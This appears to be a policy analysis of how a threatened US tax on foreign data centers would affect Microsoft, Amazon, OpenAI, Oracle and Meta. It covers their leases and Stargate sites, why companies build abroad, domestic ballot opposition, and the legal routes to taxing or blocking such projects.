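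Microsoft counts $67 billion of leased property and equipment among its own, because accounting rules treat some long leases much like purchases. A tax based on the company's balance sheet would therefore include some buildings that Microsoft does not own, which a tax based on legal title would leave out.

The amounts at stake are likely to grow. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, with some subject to conditions. They will start between the 2027 and 2033 financial years and last up to 20 years. Microsoft had also committed $34.6 billion to construction. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lease total includes many years of rent, but the gap suggests that Microsoft will depend heavily on other companies' buildings.

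Microsoft does not say how much of the $329.1 billion is for foreign sites. If a third were, that would be about $110 billion, more than all the headline sums in its table above. So the announcements may overstate Microsoft's spending on data centers in the countries they name and still omit a large part of its foreign commitments.

Leasing can be riskier than owning. If the government banned a site or refused a license for its chips, a company that owned an unfinished building could stop work and perhaps sell it, while a tenant might have to keep paying rent for a building it couldn't use, unless its lease let it leave. Renting from a neocloud shifts some of this risk to the neocloud, which normally has to deliver working capacity before it gets paid. But the tenant then depends on the neocloud's chip supply, which became less certain in November when at least two chipmakers suspended some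 shipments after the new export rules, as Deutscher reports.

### Which company has more to lose?

A tax that applied only to companies that build foreign data centers would favor Microsoft over Amazon. Microsoft rents the AI capacity at Loughton and Sines and leases most of its foreign space. Amazon also leases some foreign data centers, but it has mainly announced sites that it builds and runs itself. A tax on companies that use foreign data centers would remove most of Microsoft's advantage.

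Amazon would benefit more than Microsoft if existing campuses were exempt. Most of its recent foreign plans expand regions that already operate, such as Frankfurt, which opened in 2014. Microsoft has several newer projects, including Johor Bahru, where nearly all the spending is still to come. But the exemption would do little for Amazon if each new hall counted as a new data center. All of the €4.8 billion for Frankfurt is for 2027, and the age of the first building there would not protect it.

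A tax on AI data centers alone would also be easier for Amazon to contest. Deutscher notes that AWS has foreign sites that hold many graphics cards but also run ordinary computing, and that some of these sites predate large language models. Microsoft could make the same argument about its general cloud regions in India or Malaysia, but would have trouble making it about Loughton or Sines, where the projects are mainly meant to supply AI chips.

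Microsoft and Amazon could not easily calculate what they would owe under a tax on training, because both rent computing to customers who decide how to use it. A German carmaker could train a model on AWS chips one week and run it on the same chips the next, and Amazon would have to monitor the carmaker to know which it was doing. They would have some control over where they train their own models, but much less over where their customers train theirs.

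## What foreign sites do Oracle, OpenAI and Meta depend on?

OpenAI, Oracle and Meta are doing less of their own construction abroad than Google, Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI rents nearly everything it uses, Oracle mostly puts its servers in other companies' buildings, and Meta builds almost entirely in the United States. OpenAI also pulled back from projects in Norway and Britain in April 2026, seven months before Trump's threat.

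### OpenAI's foreign projects

Stargate is the data center program that OpenAI launched in the United States in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Later that year, OpenAI began announcing similar projects abroad, usually with a local company as the builder. The table shows the latest known stage for the first four countries and the stage at announcement for the other three.

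| Country | Planned capacity | Land and building | Owner of the chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 GW, with 200 MW in 2026 | G42 builds; landowner not named | Probably G42 | Under construction |
| Norway | 230 MW, possibly 520 MW later | Nscale, at first with Aker | Nscale | Under construction, with Microsoft as tenant |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 chips, possibly 31,000 later | Nscale | Nscale | Paused |
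| India | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW later | HyperVault, a Tata company | Not stated | Announced |
| South Korea | 20 MW at first | Ventures with Samsung and SK | Not stated | Announced in October 2025 |
| Argentina | Up to 500 MW | A group led by Sur Energy | Not stated | Letter of intent, October 2025 |
| Australia | Not stated | NextDC | Not stated | Memorandum, December 2025 |

The Norwegian site is in Narvik. Nscale planned to build it and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. The partners hoped to install 100,000 Nvidia AI chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI called itself only "an initial offtaker", or early customer for the capacity.

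OpenAI never signed a contract with Nscale. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia chips at the Stargate Norway campus, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had planned to take about half of the site directly. It will now rent capacity there through Microsoft because that costs less, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

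Nscale now runs the project alone, according to ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway*. Microsoft starts renting the new chips in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. The contractor plans to finish three buildings that year with a combined capacity of 100 MW, less than half of the original 230 MW. In September, Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) still named OpenAI as the customer, which may be out of date or may refer to the capacity that OpenAI gets through Microsoft.

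A tax on the user of a data center would need to define "user" carefully. At Narvik, Microsoft pays Nscale for the chips, but OpenAI may be the company running its models on them. The government could tax either company, or tax both and collect twice on the same servers.

The British project, Stargate UK, was less advanced. OpenAI announced it with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, for sites in north-east England, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). It was based on a memorandum of understanding with the British government, as Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* notes. OpenAI paused the project on April 9, 2026, and said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before an expected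 stock market listing.

The listing may explain OpenAI's cutback in Britain as much as electricity prices there do, because the company was cutting back everywhere. Its infrastructure plans had shrunk from $1.4 trillion to a forecast of about $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. OpenAI is already short of money for data centers, so it has less room to absorb a new tax on them, but it also has fewer foreign projects that could be taxed.

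In India, OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). OpenAI (2026) said the capacity would let its most advanced models run there and meet data residency requirements for government work. It reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India.

HyperVault has since secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). The investment could reach $7.4 billion, and the campus is meant for AI companies and hyperscalers that want to train models, according to Reuters' *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion in AI* (2026). The campus could hold all the capacity that OpenAI and Tata have discussed, but OpenAI's share may be built elsewhere.

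HyperVault, an Indian company, plans to build in phases as customers need the space, so a tax on OpenAI as a user could shrink the campus even if HyperVault paid nothing. Officials would also have to decide how much American ownership makes a builder a US company, because the American investment firm TPG agreed in 2025 to take a minority stake in HyperVault.

The same problem could arise in South Korea, where a presidential adviser said OpenAI would form joint ventures with Samsung and SK. If OpenAI owned part of a venture, its role would be closer to a builder's than in any of its other foreign projects. In Argentina and Australia, OpenAI has signed only preliminary agreements. w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026) still listed Argentina among the announced Stargate projects in April. Preliminary agreements are easy to abandon, so these two countries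 add little to what OpenAI would lose under a tax.

The list of Stargate projects also leaves out much of OpenAI's foreign computing. OpenAI buys cloud services from Microsoft and others, and in October 2025 it committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services. Some of that work may run in Microsoft's foreign data centers. A tax on those sites would raise OpenAI's costs only if Microsoft raised its prices, which would depend on their contract.

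### The Abu Dhabi campus as a worked example

Stargate UAE is the largest foreign project being built for OpenAI. It is the first 1 GW of a planned 5 GW campus, which the US and UAE governments announced during Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanked Trump for making the project possible.

None of Stargate UAE was running just before the threat. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile by the research institute Epoch AI that was updated on November 18, 2026, lists the site as under construction with 0 MW in operation. Epoch expects the first 200 MW in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. These dates are uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old. It showed two partly built structures and no clear sign of others.

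The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the first phase will probably continue with added protection against missiles and drones. The other 4 GW will probably be spread across the country, with some buildings underground. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

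Spreading the campus out could expose more of it to a tax on new data centers. A hall added to the Abu Dhabi campus might pass as an expansion of an existing site, but that would be much harder to argue for a hall built in the mountains of Fujairah.

Six companies are taking part in the first phase of Stargate UAE. The table lists their tasks as described in the partners' joint announcement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), which does not give SoftBank a specific task. The last column assumes that only US companies would pay any penalty.

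| Company | Home country | Task | Which tax could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Builds the site and probably owns the chips | None |
| OpenAI | United States | Operates the site with Oracle and uses it | A tax on operators or users |
| Oracle | United States | Operates the site with OpenAI | A tax on operators, or on chip owners if it buys any of the chips |
| Nvidia | United States | Supplies the chips | A tax on exported equipment |
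| Cisco | United States | Supplies networking and security | A tax on exported equipment |
| SoftBank | Japan | Not specified | None |

A tax on US companies that build data centers abroad would raise no money from the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi, under the most natural meaning of "build". G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the first 200 MW, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The four American companies operate the site, use it or sell equipment for it.

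The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes G42 as leading a consortium "with US partners to build and invest in AI infrastructure". An official who wanted to tax Oracle or OpenAI could cite this to argue that they are builders too. The companies could respond that the joint announcement gives the building work to G42 alone.

It is not certain who would owe a tax on chip owners, because it is unclear who will buy the chips. Epoch lists G42 as the likely owner but says reported export agreements could let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* earlier described a quota of 500,000 chips a year, with 20%, or 100,000, for G42 and the rest for American companies. If Oracle bought chips for the site, it could owe tax on some of the most expensive equipment there.

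A tax on users would affect OpenAI most directly, but the government would have to decide what to tax. Reuters puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion, and Epoch estimates $37.9 billion, so a hypothetical 10% tax on the full cost would be $3 billion to $3.8 billion. OpenAI pays for computing over time rather than paying that cost up front, so a tax on its payments would be spread over the years of its contract.

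If the tax applied only to training, part of the site would probably be exempt. The joint announcement promises fast inference, and OpenAI says the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. SemiAnalysis expects the wider campus to handle training as well.

OpenAI also has financial reasons to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed new agreements there covering energy, investment and public services. Regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. If OpenAI left Stargate UAE to avoid a tax, it could upset investors whose money it wants for its American data centers.

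### Oracle's foreign sites and its largest customer

Oracle runs cloud regions in more than 20 countries. Besides its part in Abu Dhabi, it has announced several national investments since 2024.

| Country | Announced | Sum and period |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2024 | More than $8 billion over ten years |
| Spain | June 2024 | More than $1 billion over ten years |
| Malaysia | October 2024 | More than $6.5 billion, no period given |
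| United Kingdom | March 2025 | $5 billion over five years |
| Saudi Arabia | May 2025 | $14 billion over ten years |
| Germany | July 2025 | $2 billion over five years |
| Netherlands | July 2025 | $1 billion over five years |

Excluding Malaysia, these commitments average about $4 billion a year, less than a tenth of the roughly $50 billion in capital spending that Oracle expected for the year to May 2026. The comparison is rough because the national sums can include running costs and Oracle can expand in a country without announcing a total.

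Oracle often rents data center space and fills it with its own servers. It also installs its database machines in data centers owned by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A tax on companies that build data centers would not cover most of these arrangements, but a tax on companies that own chips or servers would affect Oracle much more than OpenAI.

Oracle depends more on OpenAI than on any one foreign country. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle had $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, so OpenAI accounted for more than half of it.

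Most of OpenAI's computing capacity is in the United States, where the threatened tax would not apply. At one site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch expects the site to have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, by late 2028. That is two and a half times its projection for Stargate UAE.

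Oracle might gain if a tax led OpenAI to move work from foreign sites to American ones. Oracle's greater risk is that OpenAI buys less than it promised. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had committed to $248 billion of future leases, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract is much shorter, so Oracle could be left paying rent on space that OpenAI no longer needs. A foreign data center tax would increase this risk only if it seriously weakened OpenAI's finances.

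### Is Meta the least exposed?

Meta has built four data centers abroad, in Luleå, Sweden; Clonee, Ireland; Odense, Denmark; and Singapore. All four were operating before the threat, and the Swedish one opened in 2013, before the current AI boom. Meta dropped a plan for a fifth in Zeewolde, the Netherlands, in 2022 after local and national opposition.

In November 2025, Meta counted 30 data centers worldwide, including unfinished ones, and 26 of them were in the United States. Its largest AI projects are also there, including Hyperion in Louisiana, which will cost about $27 billion and should pass 2 GW by 2030. By comparison, Meta expected to spend about $1 billion on its Singapore site when it announced the project in 2018.

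If a tax covered only new construction, Meta would probably owe the least of the five hyperscalers, and OpenAI might owe nothing. A tax on companies that use foreign data centers would apply to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi and India. Meta has no foreign AI project of that size.

Meta would lose this advantage if the tax covered existing data centers. It owns its four foreign campuses and the servers in them and uses them for its own services, so it would have to pay whether the government taxed the builder, the owner of the chips or the user. OpenAI would pay only if the government taxed the user.

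Besides running its own data centers, Meta rents AI capacity from Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam with sites in Europe and the United States. A tax on users would apply to any of that capacity in Europe.

Meta could also serve foreign users from the United States more easily than Microsoft or Amazon could, because it has few cloud customers whose contracts require a local data center. Distance would still slow some services, and more than half of Meta's revenue comes from outside the United States and Canada.

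## Why do these companies build abroad, and could the capacity move to the United States?

American companies build data centers abroad to respond quickly to users, comply with data laws, protect against outages, satisfy customers who want local control, and get electricity. They could do most AI training in the United States without users noticing, but everyday cloud services would be much harder to move. New American sites also face long waits for grid connections and opposition from voters.

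### Response time

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A round trip on a 7,000-kilometer cable route, about the distance from the eastern United States to western Europe, therefore takes at least 70 milliseconds. Faster chips and better software cannot reduce that minimum, and network equipment adds to the delay.

Many programs send one request, wait for the answer and then send the next, so the delay can add up.

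| Cable route | Rough example | Minimum round trip | 100 requests in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | Two sites near the same city | 1 ms | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 km | Two countries in Europe | 10 ms | 1 second |
| 7,000 km | Eastern US to western Europe | 70 ms | 7 seconds |
| 15,000 km | Western US to Singapore | 150 ms | 15 seconds |

Business software is the clearest example. If a German company moved a program to Virginia but kept its database in Frankfurt, a screen that needs 100 database lookups could take seven seconds longer to load. Moving the database too would avoid most of that delay, but staff in Germany would still wait longer after each click. Delay also harms online games and live voice conversations. People usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation, and an Atlantic crossing takes a third of that.

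The extra delay hardly affects email, file backups or overnight data processing. It hardly affects streaming video either, because companies keep copies of popular films in small facilities near viewers. A chatbot that takes a second to start its answer will seem about as fast with another 70 milliseconds. An AI agent that contacts a customer's computers 1,000 times during a task would lose 70 seconds, which matters little if the task takes hours.

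### Training and inference

A training cluster can be thousands of kilometers from the people who will use the model, because a training run can last for weeks and no user is waiting for each step. Only the chips need fast links to one another. A finished model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 80 seconds. A company could finish training a model in Louisiana and run it in Frankfurt the same day.

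Inference is harder to classify. Response time is a good reason to run a voice assistant near its users but a weak one for a chatbot that spends a minute reasoning. If response time were the only concern, a company could move more of its AI work to the United States than it might admit. Inference often stays abroad because the rest of the customer's system is there. A bank that uses AI to check payments for fraud may want the model next to its payment records, and the law may determine where it keeps them.

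### Laws and contracts that require local processing

Data residency rules vary widely. The table gives three laws and two public contracts.

| Country | Law or contract | What it requires | Could a US site comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Reserve Bank of India's payment data directive, 2018 | Payment companies must store their full transaction data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of a cross-border payment | Not for storage. A company may process payments abroad if it deletes the foreign copy within a day |
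| France | Certification rules for health data hosts, revised in 2024 | Certified hosts must store health records in the European Economic Area | No |
| Germany | Section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, 2024 | Cloud services may process health and social insurance data only in Germany, the EU and similar countries, or countries whose data protection the EU has approved. The processor also needs a German office | Possibly, while the EU's approval of transfers to the US lasts |
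| Israel | Nimbus cloud contract with Google and Amazon, 2021 | The companies must build cloud sites in Israel and keep government data there | No |
| Australia | Top-secret cloud contract with Amazon, 2024 | Amazon must build data centers in Australia for defense and intelligence agencies | No |

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, allows companies to store personal data outside Europe but restricts transfers to countries with weaker protection. In 2023, the European Commission approved transfers to American companies that join a certification program. The EU's top court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a European hospital that moved its records to Virginia would risk having to move them back if the court rejected this one too.

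These rules give companies a strong reason to build some capacity in a country but a weaker reason to build a gigawatt there. India's payment data directive would not stop a company from training a general AI model in Texas, and the French rule allows a host to serve several countries from one site in Germany. The companies do not publish how much of their foreign capacity the law requires. The share is probably higher for Microsoft and Amazon, which sell to banks and governments, than for Meta.

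A customer's contract can require local storage even when no law does, because the customer's own clients may expect it. Whether the requirement comes from a law or a contract, a tax would hurt the cloud company, which would have to pay it, raise its price or lose the customer.

### Backup and local control

Cloud companies also build foreign sites so that their services keep running during outages. Amazon keeps the data centers within each of its regions no more than 100 kilometers apart, close enough for a database to update two copies at once. If a bank's system waits for the second copy to update before confirming each change to an account, it could make up to 1,000 changes a second, one after another, with the copies 100 kilometers apart, but only 14 with them 7,000 kilometers apart.

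An American site could still hold a backup that is a few seconds behind. That is recent enough for many companies, though a bank could lose the records of its last few payments if the main site failed. A European customer would also depend on undersea cables to reach the backup. When several cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025, Microsoft warned that some Azure traffic would slow down.

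The drone strikes of March 2026 hit Amazon's sites in both Bahrain and the UAE, so a customer with copies of its data in those two countries might have been better off keeping one farther away, in the United States. This supports keeping sites in several countries, which a tax on foreign construction would make more expensive.

Some customers want control over who runs a data center as well as where it is, so a local site run by an American company only partly meets their needs. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can demand data that an American company controls even if it stores the data abroad. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent.

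Companies have responded by giving local customers more control. In 2025, the German armed forces' IT company, BWI, ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in BWI's own data centers, cut off from Google's network. Moving that service to the United States would defeat its purpose. If a tax made the service too expensive, BWI would look for a European supplier before accepting an American site.

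### Electricity abroad and in the United States

Of the reasons companies build abroad, the need for power comes closest to Trump's complaint, because a company that only needs electricity could in principle get it in the United States. Google's long-term power contracts in Finland would be hard to match quickly on a crowded American grid, though grids abroad are crowded too.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in November 2026 that data centers worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. The increase equals a constant draw of about 59 GW, nearly 60 times the full planned capacity of Stargate UAE. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. The IEA named slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main limits, according to Asianet Newsable's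 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The IEA also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and that developers will not build all of them. If Google moved capacity from Finland to Northern Virginia, it would therefore exchange one crowded grid for another. But grid capacity varies within each country. Google looked for spare capacity in northern Finland, and some American regions have more of it than Virginia.

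Trump expects companies to avoid the problem by building their own power plants. A private plant can get a site running before the grid is ready, but it also needs turbines and transformers, and the IEA says power equipment is scarce. If every company builds its own plant, they may end up waiting for turbine manufacturers instead of grid operators.

### The November ballot measures

American voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they voted on them directly in 2026. News organizations gave very different totals, mainly because they counted different periods.

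Bragg cites a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, of 53 data center measures in 13 states through November. Voters favored limits in 52 of them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states on November 3 alone (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters had decided six others earlier in the year, all in favor of limits (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). Together these make 47, which matches McCauley's total for the year up to November 13 (*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

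The other six probably also come from November 3. Lundry, who ran a separate tracker, counted 47 measures that day, 46 of which went against data centers, in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Adding the six earlier votes gives exactly 53 and 52, so Ballotpedia may have added measures it had missed. Maine could account for about half of the gap, since Lundry counted seven moratoriums there, while Bonatesta counted three and a partial ban.

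*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists 13 states, but one of them, Arkansas, did not vote until December 1. If Ballotpedia's later count used the same list, only 12 states had voted by the end of November.

In each of these counts, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. They were voting on that procedure, not on whether to accept a particular data center.

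Across the 47 measures in Lundry's count, the restrictive side won 73% of about 260,000 votes. Fourteen measures banned data centers above a certain size or power demand, usually 25 MW. OpenAI's first 100 MW in India would be four times that limit. But nine of the 40 restrictive results in Bonatesta's count were not binding on officials.

After Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers, opponents of the centers turned to local ballots instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In Ohio, a proposed constitutional ban on data centers above 25 MW did not get enough signatures for the 2026 ballot. Its supporters hope to put it to voters in November 2027, Montminy reports.

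### What the polls show

National polls suggest that the local results reflect broader opposition. In the NBC News exit poll that Lundry cites, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. CBS News found the same share, with 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed. In May, Gallup had found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and that 48% of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

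Other polls found less opposition. In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put local opposition at 57%. Question wording probably explains part of the difference, since pollsters describe the distance and the facility differently.

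Opposition to data centers grows as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A president can therefore find support for building more data centers in the United States and still struggle to find towns that want them.

Much of the opposition is about money. Higher electricity bills were the top concern in a survey that OpenAI paid for, at 23%, ahead of harm from AI at 15%. Google and Meta told the Associated Press they were trying to be more open with communities, and companies are offering more money and asking for fewer tax breaks. If bills are the main problem, a company that pays for its own power could win some people over, though this would do less for residents worried about water or AI itself.

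### What the permitting bill would change

The Senate passed a bill to speed up permits by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, the day before Trump's threat. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). It was awaiting Trump's signature on December 3, according to Sweeney's *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

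The bill would limit the time opponents have to sue over a project and narrow reviews under the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act. It would also make permits harder to revoke and give the federal government more say over interstate power lines, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports one- and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews.

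This would help most with power plants and transmission lines, which often need federal approval, but many data centers are on private land and mainly need local approval. None of the changes Geman lists would overturn a town's zoning decision or a local ban, so the bill would do little about November's ballot results.

Trump's preferred bill would also make some American sites more expensive, because large computing customers would have to pay the transmission costs incurred to serve them. That is reasonable protection for households, and it could soften local opposition. But together with his threat, the bill would raise the companies' costs both at home and abroad.

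Clean energy developers, oil companies and many unions support the permitting bill. Environmental groups say it would weaken safeguards and lead to more gas plants for data centers, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Several tribal groups also oppose it. Oregon's senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands, but the Senate passed the bill without it, so federal land could remain an option for companies that cannot get local approval elsewhere.

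The deadlines may still be too long for projects that companies want to start soon. If a review began in January 2027 and took two years, construction could not start until 2029. Google plans to finish spending its €13 billion in Finland by then.

### Do willing states have room?

The administration argues that enough American communities will accept data centers if the companies pay them, and Trump has urged communities to demand payment. He also predicted that the permitting bill would "cause tremendous amounts of new building," the Associated Press reported. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) calls the bill a win for workers and families.

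The United States clearly has land for data centers. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned them by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), but that is only about 1.4% of the country's roughly 38,700 county, city and township governments. The ballot results also overstate national resistance. Montminy notes that, as of September, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most votes took place where opponents had already organized.

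But most of the other 98.6% lack the power, network links and customers that a large site needs. Opposition tends to start where developers want to build. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. That is about a seventh of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend worldwide in 2026, though the estimate also covers other developers and may span several years.

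States that held no vote may also be unwilling. The AP Voter Poll found majorities against a local data center in both Republican and Democratic states. Texas has open land and a large energy industry, but Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race there after promising to halt new data center approvals, according to Lundry. It is unclear how much of that a governor can do alone, but she would be a difficult partner for a plan to bring foreign projects to the United States. Developers have also already proposed more projects than the Texas grid can support.

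The United States could probably accommodate much of the AI training that companies now plan to do abroad, but not immediately. Any project moved to the country would compete for grid connections and equipment with almost 3,000 data centers already planned or under construction there.

For some companies, waiting could cost more than the tax. The hypothetical $10 billion site earns $1 billion a year, and a 10% tax on its construction would cost the owner $1 billion once. If moving the site to the United States delayed its opening by three years, the owner would lose about $3 billion in earnings, so it would do better to build abroad and pay the tax.

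## What legal powers could tax or block a foreign data center, and what would each cost?

Trump cannot impose a new tax on foreign data centers without Congress, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. He has more power to block a project than to tax one. He could ban transactions under an emergency law, refuse export licenses for chips, or pressure companies that need federal contracts and approvals. Tax law already favors American sites. A company that buys $10 billion of servers can cut its first-year US tax bill by $2.1 billion if it uses them at home, but by only $210 million if it uses them abroad.

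The table compares six legal routes, using the same $10 billion of servers as the example for each. The 10% rate is hypothetical, while 25% is the current US tariff on some advanced chips.

| Route | Who would act | Cost on $10 billion of servers abroad | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tax law | Congress and the president | $1 billion at the invented 10% rate | Needs Democratic votes from January |
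| Import tariff | President or trade officials | Nothing, or $2.5 billion if the servers pass through the US | Applies only to goods that enter the US |
| Emergency powers | President | No tax, but possibly the whole project | Allows bans but not taxes |
| Investment limits | Treasury Department | No tax, but possibly the whole project | Existing limits mainly concern China |
| Export licenses | Commerce Department | No tax, but no chips to run | Commerce cannot charge for a license |
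| Informal pressure | White House and agencies | Whatever the company agrees to | Few, unless the company sues |

### A new tax law

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and bills that raise revenue must start in the House of Representatives. The Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the framers gave the president no share of that power. The administration's lawyers conceded in that case that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

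Trump would therefore need votes in Congress, where he is about to lose his majority. Democrats will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026).

Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress takes office in January, so in theory they could pass a tax with a simple majority, through the special budget procedure they used for the 2025 tax law. But that procedure takes several votes in each chamber, and in early December they had less than a month left to write the tax from scratch. Even the 2025 law left out a 15% corporate rate that Trump had proposed for domestic manufacturers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that encourage domestic investment*.

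Many Democrats won in November after promising to restrict data centers, and this tax would encourage companies to build more of them in American towns. Those Democrats might oppose it even if they like the idea of taxing large technology companies. The tax could still become part of a deal on one of the 12 spending bills that Congress has to pass each year. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals," according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

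Congress could settle the questions Trump left open, including whether the builder, the chips' owner or the user pays. But the Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports, so it could not tax Nvidia's chips or Cisco's networking equipment as they leave the United States for Abu Dhabi. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any tax on owning property among the states by population. That would be unworkable for foreign data centers, because a state with no technology companies would owe as much per resident as California. Congress would more likely tax the act of building or operating a site, or the income the site earns.

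Congress has taxed investment abroad before. In 1964, to slow the flow of dollars out of the country, it passed the Interest Equalization Tax, which charged Americans up to 15% when they bought foreign stocks and bonds. The tax applied from July 1963, when President John F. Kennedy proposed it, so companies cannot assume that a new tax would exempt everything they spend before it passes.

### Why a tariff would miss a building in Finland

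A tariff is a tax on goods that enter the United States. The concrete for Google's data center in Muhos, Finland, will never enter the country, and the servers can ship there directly from a factory in Taiwan. If Trump raised tariffs on Finnish goods, American importers of Finnish paper and machinery would pay more, but Google would owe nothing on its data center.

Trump has several tariff laws to choose from, each with its own limits:

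- Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows up to 15% for 150 days.
- Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows up to 50%, against countries that discriminate against American trade.
- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 has no fixed cap, but the Commerce Department must first find that the imports threaten national security.
- Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 has no fixed cap either, but trade officials must first investigate the foreign country's practices.

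A company that wanted to challenge one of these tariffs would have to sue in the Court of International Trade.

Section 301 comes closest to covering a foreign data center, because it also allows fees on a foreign country's services. Officials would first have to find that Finland had harmed American commerce, which would be hard to argue because Finland has welcomed a €13 billion American investment. The fee also would not apply to work the Finnish sites do for European users.

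Trump already has one tariff that can make foreign sites more expensive, but only if their chips pass through the United States. In January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposed a 25% tariff under Section 232 on certain advanced chips and products that contain them. The tariff exempts chips for US data centers, but a company that imports chips and then re-exports them to a data center in Finland must pay it and gets no refund. The tariff on $10 billion of servers would be $2.5 billion if it applied to their full value. A company can avoid it by shipping the servers directly to Finland.

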